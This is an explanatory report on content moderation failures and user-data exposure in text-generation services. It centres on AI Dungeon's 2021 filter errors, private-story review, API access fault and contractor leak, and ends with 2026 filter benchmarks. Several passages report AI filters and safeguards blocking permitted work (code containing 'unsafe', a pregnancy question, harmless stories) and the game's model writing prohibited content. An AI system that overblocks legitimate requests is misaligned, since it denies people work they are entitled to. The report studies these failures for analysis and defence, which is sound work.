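# Content moderation failures and exposure of user data in deployed text-generation services

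## How a text service checks content and keeps conversations

A text-generation service returns text from a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of writing to continue or answer what a user types. Chatbots are the best-known kind, and others include companion apps, interactive story games and customer-service assistants. The company that offers the service to users is the deployer, and the company that runs the model is the model provider. One company can fill both roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but many deployers rent a model from another company. The model provider may not have built the model. Microsoft, for example, hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud and promises customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts.

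Deployers have to stop some text from appearing, such as sexual content involving minors or encouragement of self-harm. They use a moderation policy, which is a set of written rules on what users and models may produce, and content filters, which automatically block, flag or reroute messages. They also hold users' conversations, which many users regard as private. Moderation conflicts with that privacy because a person or program has to read a conversation to moderate it, and in practice the company often keeps the conversation too.

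### The path of a message

A message goes from the user's app or browser to the deployer's server. The server identifies the user, then combines the message with the deployer's instructions for the model and the earlier turns of the conversation. It has to resend those turns because the model retains nothing between requests; Microsoft describes its hosted models as "stateless". A chatbot can therefore refer back to yesterday's conversation only if a copy was stored, usually in the deployer's own database. Access control protects that copy by having the server check that whoever requests a record is entitled to it. If the server skips this check, a stranger can retrieve other people's conversations even when the app doesn't list them in its menus.

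A filter checks the text before it reaches the model. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guide to a filter service that Amazon's cloud business sells to deployers, describes a common sequence. The filter checks the input against all the policies the deployer has switched on at the same time, which saves time. If the input breaches any of them, the user gets a fixed "blocked" message and the system discards the model call.

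Most such filters grade text and act only above a threshold. Microsoft, for example, sorts text into four severity levels for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and by default blocks only the medium and high levels. A false negative is prohibited text that a filter lets through, and a false positive is permitted text that it flags. *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, 2026), a complaint on Microsoft's support forum, describes a false positive at a forensic engineering firm whose staff used an AI agent to search the firm's own case files. When they searched for forklift accidents, the violence filter cut off the answer. One customer's account cannot show how common such errors are, but court records and insurance claims contain the same kind of descriptions.

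Apart from errors caused by thresholds, a filter can miss harmful text because it never receives it. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a deployer can have the filter evaluate only the user's input, leaving out the conversation history, search results and system instructions. A request that is harmful only in light of earlier turns may then look innocent. The check can also fail entirely, and someone has to decide in advance what happens to messages when it does. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, a setup guide for a gateway called AISIX that applies Amazon's filter to passing traffic, distinguishes "fail-open" behaviour, in which messages continue unchecked, from "fail-closed" behaviour, in which they stop. AWS also updates the models behind its filters automatically, which can change a deployer's error rates, so it advises deployers to keep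 testing.

Some deployers then send the message through a router, a service that passes each request on to one of several model hosts. OpenRouter tells customers that their text goes through "multiple touchpoints". By default it stores only metadata, such as the length of a request and the time it took, though it also samples a small number of prompts to sort them anonymously by category. Customers who let it use their text get a 1% discount. It screens all traffic for child sexual abuse material and may keep flagged content for human review. OpenRouter lists hosts that do not routinely store anything, hosts that may keep any request to prevent abuse, and hosts that keep text for a set period and in some cases train on it. If it cannot establish a host's policy, it marks that host as both keeping and training on data, according to OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention*. The deployer can use these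 labels to exclude hosts, but the app's users will rarely know that this choice exists.

The model provider runs the model and usually adds checks of its own. Microsoft filters prompts and replies in real time and separately looks for recurring signs of abuse in each customer's traffic. If it finds any, it may take a sample of prompts and replies, which AI models review first and employees review if necessary.

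The model's reply then goes through an output check, which can replace it with a blocked message or mask personal details. Many chatbots display a reply piece by piece as the model produces it, and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for checking such replies. In the default mode, the system holds each piece back until the scan finishes, which slows the reply. In the asynchronous mode, the system sends each piece immediately and scans it in the background, so users may see prohibited text before the filter stops the rest. This mode cannot mask personal information. AWS's filters also exclude the "reasoning content" that some models write before they answer, so this text goes unfiltered by AWS even if a deployer shows or stores it.

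A service can also handle sensitive content without blocking it. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. When a service does block text, the text may still be stored. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that all blocked content appears as plain text in the deployer's invocation logs, which record each call to the model, if the deployer has turned them on. One of the guardrail's filters catches personal information, so an address or identity number that it blocks can still be readable in the logs.

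Human review is the last step in checking content. OpenAI uses classifiers, blocklists and user reports to find possible violations, and its staff may then read the flagged content. Conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else go to a small trained team, which can ban the account and, as OpenAI stated in 2025, may refer an imminent threat to the police. Some readers are not employees, because OpenAI also sends selected portions of consumer content to outside service providers for safety work and for data annotation, in which people label text. It stores content on those providers' systems as well as its own.

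### Why moderation leads to stored conversations

Retention means how long, and in what form, a company keeps conversations. A filter that judges one message at a time does not need stored conversations. OpenAI offers deployers a moderation endpoint, an interface that scores the text they submit, and keeps no copy of that text. Companies store conversations to check whether a flag was correct, investigate an account, or look for a pattern across many messages. They keep flagged conversations much longer than ordinary ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has separate rules for chats that a business user deletes and chats that its classifiers flag.

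| Service | What the company keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint (OpenAI) | No text | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's API for deployers, default logs (OpenAI) | Prompts, replies and classifier results | Up to 30 days, or longer for legal or safety reasons |
| OpenAI's API, stored conversations (OpenAI) | The conversation | Until deletion |
| ChatGPT temporary chats (OpenAI) | A copy for safety purposes | Up to 30 days |
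| Claude business chats after deletion by the user (Anthropic) | A back-end copy | Up to 30 days |
| Claude business chats that classifiers flag (Anthropic) | Inputs and outputs, plus classifier scores | Up to 2 years for the text and 7 years for the scores |

The last two rows show how a filter's mistakes become a privacy problem. If a conversation is flagged, the service may keep it for two years instead of a month and show it to a reviewer. When the flag is a false positive, this happens to a user who has broken no rule. A stricter threshold will generally produce more false positives, so a deployer that tightens its filter may also end up storing more sensitive text.

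Some customers try to avoid storage through zero data retention (ZDR), a contractual setting under which a provider promises not to store prompts or outputs. The promise has exceptions. In *API and data retention*, Anthropic promises not to keep text at rest after returning the response, but it may hold a flagged session for up to two years, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for sessions that are not flagged. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for specific models to investigate severe risks, and its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag. OpenRouter does not count a temporary copy in a host's memory as retention. ZDR also binds only the provider, so a deployer with such a contract can still keep every conversation in its own database indefinitely.

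In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly about whether zero data retention (ZDR) was still safe to offer for their strongest models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect on June 9, requires business customers who had ZDR to accept 30-day retention if they want to use those models. Anthropic argues that a classifier can detect some misuse, such as an espionage or extortion campaign, only by comparing many requests. The company lets only a small set of approved reviewers read the stored text, and it records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI agreed some misuse appears only in patterns across requests but continued to offer ZDR.

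OpenAI and Anthropic have both described systems that give customers control of stored conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that keeps the text on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated checks look across related requests and send OpenAI the type and severity of a problem without the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes a similar system, in which logs can be stored in the customer's own cloud account and flags go to the customer's staff, who decide what they mean.

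These designs answer an objection from banks, hospitals and law firms, which often cannot let an outsider read their files. They do less for members of the public who use a chatbot built on one of these models, because the "customer" in the arrangement is the deployer. Their conversations still exist, and the safety of those conversations now depends on the deployer's access control. People who use Claude directly on a consumer plan saw no change in June because Anthropic, as it noted, was already retaining their conversations.

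### Three ways conversations get out

In a security fault, a stored conversation reaches someone the company never meant to see it. The server may lack an access check, an engineer may leave a database open to the internet, or a thief may use a stolen password. The story game AI Dungeon had such a fault in 2021. Companies seldom deny that such a fault is a failure, but they may dispute how many people it affected.

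A misleading feature exposes text even when it works as designed. Suppose a "share" button creates a public web page. The user expects one friend to read it, but a search engine can find the page and show it in results to anyone. Nobody has broken in, and the company can point out that the user pressed the button. Whether that is a fair answer depends largely on what the user saw on the screen when pressing the button.

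The remaining route is a use that the policy permits but users do not expect. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that authorised staff and service providers may access their content to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. The disclosure is clear enough to anyone who reads it, but many people type things into a chatbot that they would not say to a stranger, which suggests that they do not expect anyone to read them.

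The boundaries are not always sharp. A third-party tracker, an analytics or advertising script from another company that runs inside a web page, might collect more of a conversation than the deployer realised, under a privacy policy that allows trackers in general. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because better access control would stop an intruder but not an authorised contractor, and clearer wording on a button would not protect an open database. Deleting conversations sooner helps in most cases because it leaves less text to expose, but it does not remove copies that have already left the service.

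### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about these failures is uneven. A single case can show in detail how a filter or a server failed, but it gives little evidence of how often others fail. Laboratory tests measure error rates on prompts that researchers chose, not on users' messages. Legal filings sometimes quote conversations and internal records that nobody else could obtain, but lawyers select them to win, and many allegations never come to trial. Breach reports usually establish what an outsider could have read, which may be far more than anyone took. Measurements of shared conversations or network traffic can cover many users or apps, but only the part that researchers can observe. Leaked documents give the closest view of reviewers' daily work, but outsiders often cannot confirm that the documents are complete or still in force.

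## AI Dungeon in 2021: one case in detail

In spring 2021, the story game AI Dungeon had a failed content filter, a security fault and a leak by a contractor within about six weeks. The three incidents had separate causes, but each exposed private stories that players had written with the game's language model. The filter and the leak both arose from efforts to detect sexual content involving minors.

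Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the case. Latitude, the Utah company that makes the game, wrote its fullest accounts after it had replaced OpenAI as its main supplier, when it wanted to regain players' trust. The person who found the security fault published the details to put pressure on Latitude. Journalists relied largely on interviews and on screenshots posted by annoyed players. Latitude's admissions about its own conduct deserve more weight than its complaints about OpenAI, since it had little reason to invent them. AI Dungeon was also an unusual service, small and popular for adult fiction, so figures from it may not apply to ordinary chatbots.

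### The game and its early filters

Nick Walton, then a student at Brigham Young University, built the first version of AI Dungeon at a hackathon in spring 2019. A player types what a character does or says, and the model writes the next part of the story. According to Aaron Reed's *2019*, a chapter in a history of text games, the version Walton released that December used GPT-2, a model OpenAI had made freely available, and drew 100,000 players within a week. Walton founded Latitude with his brother to turn the game into a business. In mid-2020 the company added GPT-3, a far larger model that OpenAI ran itself and rented to customers, which made Latitude a deployer and OpenAI its model provider.

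Sexual content was an issue from the start. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Wired, 2021) reported that some players valued the game's fluency with it, while others complained that the game brought up sexual themes unprompted. In the early months, players also noticed that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes, and posted about this online. Latitude added an optional "safe mode" that removed suggestions containing certain words, but some players found that the model then used euphemisms. In 2020 the company also tried automatically replacing the word "rape" with "respect", then dropped the idea. Both measures targeted particular words, but a language model can describe the same scene in other words.

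OpenAI required most of its customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude. In February 2021 Walton told Utah Business, a regional magazine, that Latitude had no intention of policing players' stories and preferred to give people ways to avoid content they did not want to see, but two months later its staff were reading private stories.

### The April filter

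Latitude and OpenAI give different accounts of how the prohibited stories were discovered. OpenAI told Wired that it found them in April 2021 through a new monitoring system, which showed that certain players' inputs were leading the model to write sexual scenes with children in them. It then asked Latitude to act immediately. According to *OpenAI and Filters*, a Latitude help page that also serves as an apology, Latitude itself discovered in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and it started the discussion with OpenAI.

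Both accounts could be true, but they call for different remedies. A deployer can moderate published stories without reading private ones. OpenAI's system examined what players typed, and a model receives private and public stories in the same way.

OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit this material. Latitude says it agreed with the new rule but complains about the deadline. By its account, it could either write its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude feared that OpenAI would otherwise cut it off, so it rushed out its own filter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Wired that some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one". He was talking about whether to prohibit the content, which hardly anyone disputed, whereas Latitude's difficulty was detecting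 it among millions of other stories.

The filter went live on April 26 according to Utah Business, or on April 27 according to the security researcher whose report appeared that week. Latitude gave players no warning. Some saw an error message, "The AI doesn't know what to say", and began to speculate about censorship. The company then explained in a blog post that the test covered sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including fantasy content. It promised to keep supporting consensual adult content, violence and profanity.

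The filter flagged far more than that policy covered. In the best-known example, the phrase "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player whose character was a mother. The filter stopped the game from mentioning her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. It also flagged the same player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, just after the player typed a swear word. TechSpot (2021) found a complaint that the filter had flagged a question mentioning a boy in a green jacket.

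Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes the filter as a blocklist, a list of forbidden terms, that applied both to what players typed and to what the model wrote. The examples fit that description, since an age, a word for a child or a swear word seems to have been enough to trigger the filter, whatever the sentence was about. But screenshots cannot establish the exact rule, and Vice and Latitude describe it more loosely as an algorithm and a "simple filter solution".

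The filter also missed prohibited text. Vice saw screenshots of passages it thought the filter should have flagged, and a user quoted by TechSpot made the same complaint. A filter that reacts to single words can easily flag harmless text that contains them and miss harmful text that doesn't.

It is much less clear how often the filter failed. Screen Rant (2021), in an article revised in June, judged that the system worked for the most part and that false flags seemed to be the exception. By then Latitude had had more than a month to adjust it. Latitude later conceded that even players who understood OpenAI's policy had trouble writing stories because of all the false positives. None of these accounts gives the number of messages flagged or the share of flags that were correct, so nobody can calculate the filter's precision from them. Players' screenshots make any filter look worse than it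 is because they rarely show correct flags.

The first version of the system banned accounts automatically, and Latitude admits that it banned some people wrongly. A wrongful ban is worse for a player than a wrongly blocked sentence, which the player can rephrase. A banned player may lose access to months of writing and has to persuade the company to reverse the decision.

### Staff reading private stories

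Latitude's blog post also disclosed that the company reviewed flagged content to improve the detection model, enforce its policies and comply with the law. The company later described the procedure on Discord, the chat service where many players gathered. The moderator would stop reading if a flag looked wrong, but if it looked right, the moderator "may look at the user's other stories" for further signs of prohibited use.

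Walton told Vice that staff looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that broke the terms of service, and that a Latitude developer then checked whether the automated system had been accurate. The second statement undercuts the first, because a developer has to read at least part of a story to find that a flag is wrong, so staff must also have read stories that broke no rule. Latitude had about 20 employees at the time, and by Walton's account a developer did the checking rather than a specialist moderator.

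Players objected mainly to Latitude reading their private stories. Those who spoke to Wired and Vice generally accepted that the company should police public content, and several accepted the ban on sexual content involving minors. One told Wired that the community felt betrayed that Latitude would read "private fictional literary content". Another had used the game to deal with childhood sexual abuse, and described it as a therapeutic tool because the player could pause or rewrite a scene. A filter for this subject would have trouble telling such writing from the material it was meant to stop, and a moderator would have to read the story to tell the difference.

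The commercial damage came quickly. Utah Business reported that the game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8 out of 5, fell to 2.6. It also reported that the chat server of a new competitor, NovelAI, grew from nothing to more than 6,000 members in a few days. NovelAI had no product yet, so joining showed only interest, but it planned to use an open model. If those players moved because of the stricter filter, OpenAI would no longer be able to monitor their use.

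Latitude ended manual moderation in August 2021. It now says it agreed with players who called the practice an invasion of privacy. It also says it had to read stories to comply with OpenAI's policy, but in a blog post at the time it also gave other reasons, including improving the filter.

### Unsafe text in the training data

Players discovered what *OpenAI and Filters* calls "unsafe data" in the texts Latitude had used to fine-tune OpenAI's model to write like an adventure game. Latitude concedes that it should have screened the texts first. It removed the unsafe ones and trained a new model, but says it later found that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data too. Latitude admits that, as a result, the game kept writing prohibited content into players' stories, and some of those players were then banned "for content they didn't write".

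Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce text like its training examples, including text on the same subjects. An AI Dungeon story alternates between the player's words and the model's, and the game resends the recent part with each request, so an unwanted passage by the model shapes the next reply unless the player deletes it. If the deployer filters the model's text and bans the account holder for it, it will punish players for its own choice of training data.

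Outside evidence supports the part about fine-tuning. Reed reports that Walton fine-tuned the December 2019 version on interactive stories copied from ChooseYourStory.com, a site where amateurs publish them. Some of the site's authors were upset to find their work in a public file, and later noticed their characters' names turning up suspiciously often in AI Dungeon stories. The hobbyists who made *Spring Dragon*, a later attempt to recreate the game's GPT-3 version, trained another model on the text file that had come with the 2019 release. They believed Latitude had used the same file for GPT-3, and list dozens of names of people, places and factions that users should expect to recur. If names from a small set of amateur stories could recur, the stories' sexual content could too. Players quoted by Screen Rant had already suspected in June 2021 that the unprompted scenes came from this material.

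However, this evidence concerns names and comes from people's memories of the game. It cannot show how much of the prohibited output came from the fine-tuning texts, OpenAI's base model, or players who asked for it. The claim about the base model rests on Latitude's word. It is plausible, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a vast amount of web text, but it also shifts part of the blame to a former supplier.

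The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, files the case as *Incident 402* under a title that begins "Players Manipulated GPT-3-Powered Game". The entry cites only one report, from Wired, and names Latitude as the party harmed. Some players did seek out prohibited content, as Latitude and OpenAI both say. But the entry doesn't mention that Latitude had trained its model on unsafe text and banned players for what it produced.

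### The interface fault

Latitude had learned of a separate problem a week before the filter. On April 18 a security researcher who uses the name AetherDevSecOps found that anyone could retrieve players' unpublished stories through the game's programming interface, the set of functions that the app calls on the server. The researcher told Latitude the next day and published a report on GitHub, a code-sharing site, after the company had fixed the fault. The report also circulated as *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021).

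The weak point was the function for voting on a story. When a player voted, the app sent the server the story's number, and the server returned that story's record. The requester could choose which parts of the record to receive, including the full text and the author's username. The server did not check whether the requester was allowed to see the record, so a requester could obtain a stranger's private story by voting on it.

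Several other weaknesses made it possible to use this flaw to copy the whole collection. Latitude numbered its records in sequence, so a program could start at one and count upwards. Nothing stopped a single user from making about 1,000 requests a minute, and the engineers received no alert when someone voted faster than any human could. Anyone could also get a complete list of the interface's functions, which made the faulty one easier to find. Stories going back to December 2019 were at risk, and the researcher estimated from the record numbers that there were about 50 million of them.

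The researcher considered the sequential numbers by far the most serious mistake, because with random identifiers an intruder would have needed a second flaw to learn which records existed. Random identifiers would have made bulk copying much harder, but because the access check was missing, anyone who came across a private story's identifier could still have opened the story.

AetherDevSecOps had reported the same fault once before. Latitude fixed it that time too, but it came back. The second time, the researcher found it in several places, including the functions for saving stories, posting comments and sending feedback. Latitude switched off about half a dozen functions in response, so players could no longer send feedback through the site in the same week that the new filter was producing errors for them to report. Apparently, players were not told that their messages weren't being received.

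To measure how sensitive the exposed text was, the researcher downloaded about 343,000 adventures (the game's term for stories) that players had created from April 15 to the start of April 19. The researcher discarded the model's text, multiplayer games, opening prompts, copied adventures and anything beyond a user's fifth adventure. This left 188,000 adventures containing 3.9 million player inputs, or about 21 inputs each.

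A program searched those inputs for two groups of words. An adventure counted as explicit if it contained a word that people use only in a sexual sense, and 31.4% did. It counted as not safe for work if it contained either such a word or one that is often sexual, and 46.3% did. The researcher called these figures lower bounds because the word lists were incomplete. That is only partly right, since a word list also counts some innocent stories. A single ambiguous word among some 21 inputs was enough to put an adventure in the larger group. Much the same technique had flagged the laptop. The 31.4% figure is more reliable because the words behind it had fewer innocent uses.

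The figures also count adventures, not people, so the researcher's phrase "almost half of the userbase" does not follow from them. Vice's opening paragraph turned the larger figure into a claim that about half the game's content was pornography. Still, this is the only count in these accounts, as Latitude declined to give Wired its own. If roughly a third of the stories were explicit, a thief could have used them for blackmail, and staff checking flagged stories would have seen a lot of lawful adult fiction.

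Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability* confirms the fault and states that, to the company's knowledge, only the person who reported it used it to obtain data. This reassurance is limited because the fault had been open at least once before, and Latitude, which had no alerts at the time, could have found earlier intruders only by searching old records. The company also says the intrusion began on April 15. The researcher began on April 18 and gives April 15 as the creation date of the oldest stories in the download, so Latitude may have confused the two dates.

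Latitude and the researcher also disagree about why the details became public. Latitude says it took too long to tell players because it wanted its findings to be complete, and that this led the researcher to go public. The researcher says that quiet reporting had failed the first time, and that publicity would give Latitude a reason to keep the fault from returning. Latitude agreed to more automated testing and planned further security tests. The researcher had downloaded several hundred thousand private stories. The researcher says these have been deleted, though players cannot verify this, and that the published data contained only phrases found in at least ten adventures.

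### The contractor leak

On May 27, 2021, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the excerpts to a worker at Taskup, a company Latitude had never hired. OpenAI investigated and found that it had sent text to a vendor for data labelling, and that the vendor had used Taskup.

The worker labelled text for OpenAI's effort to detect sexual content involving children. Some of that text came from AI Dungeon, and Latitude says OpenAI shared it without Latitude's knowledge or permission. Players' stories had passed from Latitude to OpenAI, then to the vendor, to Taskup and to the worker. A month earlier, Walton had told the press that a Latitude developer reviewed flagged cases. If Latitude did not know about the labelling, Walton was describing only the part of the review that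 the company knew about.

No technical safeguard at Latitude would have stopped this leak, because the worker had been given the text to read. Latitude could have negotiated limits on what OpenAI shared, and OpenAI could have sent less text, removed identifying details or kept the work in-house. The worker also claimed to have information that would identify a player. Latitude did not collect real names, but it thinks a player may have typed names and places into a story. The worker never published that information. OpenAI stopped sending samples to the vendor.

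Latitude delayed telling its players about this incident too, and gives two reasons. Its lawyers advised it to say nothing until it had reported the leak to the authorities in every jurisdiction covered by the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Latitude now calls that advice unnecessary and the delay a mistake, and it no longer works with those lawyers. OpenAI also had to approve all communications at the time, and approval took longer than Latitude would have liked. The second reason, if accurate, is more worrying for other deployers, because a model provider involved in a leak could delay the warning to the people affected. Latitude says it told players immediately when an outsider gained access to its storage servers in August 2022.

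Many players thought the interface fault and the contractor leak were one event because they were disclosed so close together, but better access control would have prevented only the interface fault.

### Policy changes since August 2021

By May 2021 OpenAI was requiring Latitude to use its filters after all, a spokesperson told Wired, and these blocked more than Latitude's own rules did. In mid-August the two companies agreed on a compromise, according to Latitude's announcement, which Techdirt quotes. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would now send the request to Latitude's own models instead of stopping. This let OpenAI keep its models away from content it did not want, while players could continue stories that Latitude allowed. Players whose requests went to Latitude's models got slower replies.

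Latitude later changed its main model supplier and rearranged its systems so that they no longer depended on a single supplier. It also adopted what it calls the "Walls Approach", under which it limits the model and no longer punishes players for private play. According to Latitude's *How does content moderation work?*, the game generates several possible replies to each input, and if one fails the filter, the player receives another. If none passes, a message explains what happened and suggests ways to continue. The filter is meant to stop content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Nothing players do in unpublished, single-player stories leads to a flag, suspension or ban.

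This removes the worst result of a false positive, which was losing an account. A mistaken block now only interrupts the player for a moment. Players are also no longer unfairly banned for text the model wrote. It is less clear whether the new filter catches more prohibited text than the old one. Latitude reports that players rarely have trouble with it, but this is evidence about false positives, not about missed text. A player who wanted prohibited text in a private story has no reason to complain about receiving it, and no moderator will see it.

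Latitude applies stricter rules to anything players publish. Its *Community Guidelines*, last amended in November 2025, require an age rating for published stories and prohibit some subjects, including sexual content involving real or fictional minors and the promotion of self-harm. Penalties range from a changed rating to a ban for serious or repeated violations. An automatic tool suggests the ratings, and creators can ask a person to check them. The *Voyage Community Guidelines* make the same distinction between published and unpublished content on Voyage, a newer role-playing platform that Latitude opened to the public in August 2026. Unlike the AI Dungeon rules, they prohibit publishing any explicit sexual content.

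Private stories still leave Latitude's servers. The game has to send text to whichever company runs the model, and also sends the model's replies to Hive, a firm that scores their safety against a level the player has chosen. According to Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon*, Hive deletes the text immediately and does not read it or train on it. This promise is stronger than any Latitude has described OpenAI making in 2021, but players again depend on a company they did not choose.

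Latitude now encrypts stories as well. Its *How does AI Dungeon encrypt player data?* acknowledges that the company keeps the keys on its own servers, partly because players who forgot their passwords would otherwise lose their stories, and that it must decrypt the text before a model can use it. This encryption helps if a thief copies the stored files without the keys. It would not necessarily have stopped the 2021 interface fault from exposing stories, because a server that decrypts stories on request will also decrypt them for a stranger if it fails to check who is asking.

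Latitude's statements about human review do not quite agree. *How does content moderation work?* promises that people never review cases where the model hits its limits. *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* makes exceptions for players who give permission during a support request or submit feedback on the model. *What are the AI Safety Settings?* says that the filter for sexual content involving minors is "not always 100% accurate". A player who thinks the filter has made a mistake can press a button to continue, which also sends the story for review so that Latitude can improve the filter.

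Latitude presumably treats pressing the button as consent, although a player may only want to get back to the game. The company says that the story goes to review anonymously, but removing the account name would not remove a real name that the player had typed into the story, as Latitude suspects happened with the text that reached Taskup.

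## Tests of how filter design changes errors

Controlled tests can measure how often a filter is wrong, which AI Dungeon players' screenshots could not. Researchers collect messages, decide which ones break a rule, run several filters over them and count the errors. The detection rate is the share of prohibited messages that a filter catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of permitted messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that break the rules. It also depends on how common prohibited messages are, so when these are rare, a filter can score well on both rates and still be wrong about most of what it flags.

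### Four kinds of filter

A word-list filter checks text for forbidden terms or simple patterns of terms. It takes very little compute, and a developer can see why it flagged something. It doesn't account for what a sentence means, which is why AI Dungeon's filter flagged a mention of a laptop.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to give each text a score, usually between 0 and 1. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one from the AI company Reflection. It reads a request or a reply and returns 14 scores, one for each category of harm, without writing any text. The deployer then sets a threshold. Changing the rules is harder, because the classifier learned them from its examples and must be retrained.

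A classifier can detect a threat that contains no forbidden word, but it may also flag harmless text that resembles its harmful examples. *RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive health information, found that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the question "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence. The trade publication it-daily reported that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked or rerouted programming work when files contained terms such as "unsafe" or "hook", which are common in code. Such reports cannot prove that the words alone caused the blocks, but the errors closely resemble those of a word list.

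Some language models judge whether a text breaks a written policy supplied with it. OpenAI released two of these, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. A deployer can change the rules by editing the policy, and a moderator can check the reasoning that the model writes out. OpenAI recommends them for subtle subjects, for deployers with too few labelled examples to train a classifier, and for work where a clear explanation matters more than speed.

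OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test that gave the models several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the model judged the text correctly under every policy. The 120b model did this 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 model. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than a model reasoning from the policy alone.

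The wording of the instructions also affects errors. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested how well general-purpose models sort harmful requests from harmless ones. GPT-5.2 was right 93.9% of the time with a very short instruction and 89.8% with a longer one that listed the categories of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved with the longer instruction, from 74.5% to 84.5%. A deployer therefore cannot assume that more detailed instructions will reduce errors, or that instructions written for one model will suit another.

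Finally, the model provider can train the main model itself to refuse. This needs no extra system, but it gives the deployer no score and no adjustable threshold. In OpenAI's tests, its open model gpt-oss-120b never produced unsafe text on an older set of requests about non-violent wrongdoing. On a newer set, with longer conversations closer to real use, it avoided unsafe text only 69.2% of the time. OpenAI made the newer set difficult on purpose, so the model probably fails less often in everyday use, but the older set had become too easy to reveal the problem. All four kinds of filter catch less when people disguise what they want, which is one reason providers add separate classifiers to a model's own refusals.

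### Thresholds and base rates

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages and 0.1% of them break the rules, so 1,000 are prohibited and 999,000 are permitted. A filter that catches 95% of the prohibited messages and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones will catch 950, miss 50 and raise 9,990 false alarms. Its precision is 950 out of 10,940 flagged messages, or about 8.7%. More than nine out of ten flags are wrong, although the filter's error rates sound low.

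Now suppose the deployer raises the threshold so that the filter catches 80% of the prohibited messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It catches 800, misses 200 and raises 999 false alarms. Precision rises to about 44%.

If a person reads every flagged message, and each comes from a different conversation, the lower threshold exposes 10,940 private conversations and the higher one exposes 1,799. At two minutes per message, the reading takes about 365 hours at the lower threshold and 60 at the higher one. The lower threshold finds 150 more violations, but reviewers also have to read 8,991 more messages that contain no violation, or about 60 for each additional violation found. A company might accept that to find a threat to someone's life, but it would be hard to justify for swearing. The exposure can be larger still, because a reviewer may open the rest of the conversation to understand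 the flagged message.

Precision also changes with the base rate. If 1% of messages broke the rules instead of 0.1%, the first setting would have a precision of about 49%, and if half of them did, it would be about 99%. Test sets contain far more harmful text than most services do. About 46% of the requests in the set used by Ovalle and colleagues are harmful, as are 79% of those in the *BELLS-O* input set. Many evaluations report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. A high F1 score on such a set is a poor guide to how many innocent conversations a deployer's reviewers would open.

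Some filters also miss many more harmful requests when their threshold is raised. Ovalle and colleagues tested how much each model caught when it could flag no more than a fixed share of safe messages. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, caught 87.3% of harmful requests with a limit of 10% but only 46.6% with a limit of 5%. The Iris classifier fell much less, from 88.6% to 78.6%. Models that reason before a verdict tend to give scores near 0 or 1, so a higher threshold discards many correct flags along with the wrong ones. A deployer that wanted fewer false alarms from such a model might do better to rewrite the policy than to raise the threshold.

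### What the 2026 comparisons found

*BELLS-O* is the broader of the two main comparisons, and none of its researchers sells filters. Waibl and colleagues tested 24 systems on 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless requests, five times each. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, an open filter model, was the most accurate. It caught 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. A general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless requests, but took 0.72 seconds per request, compared with 0.19 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B.

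Several widely available filters did much worse. OpenAI's free moderation model caught 74.1%, Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4% and the small ShieldGemma-2B only 18.3%. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 89.6% but flagged a fifth of the harmless requests.

The test found no false positives among 300 harmless requests, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.3%, according to the researchers' 95% interval. On the imaginary service above, that rate would produce about 13,000 false alarms per million messages. The test is too small to distinguish a filter that wrongly flags 1% of permitted messages from one that wrongly flags 0.1%, and that difference determines how many conversations people read.

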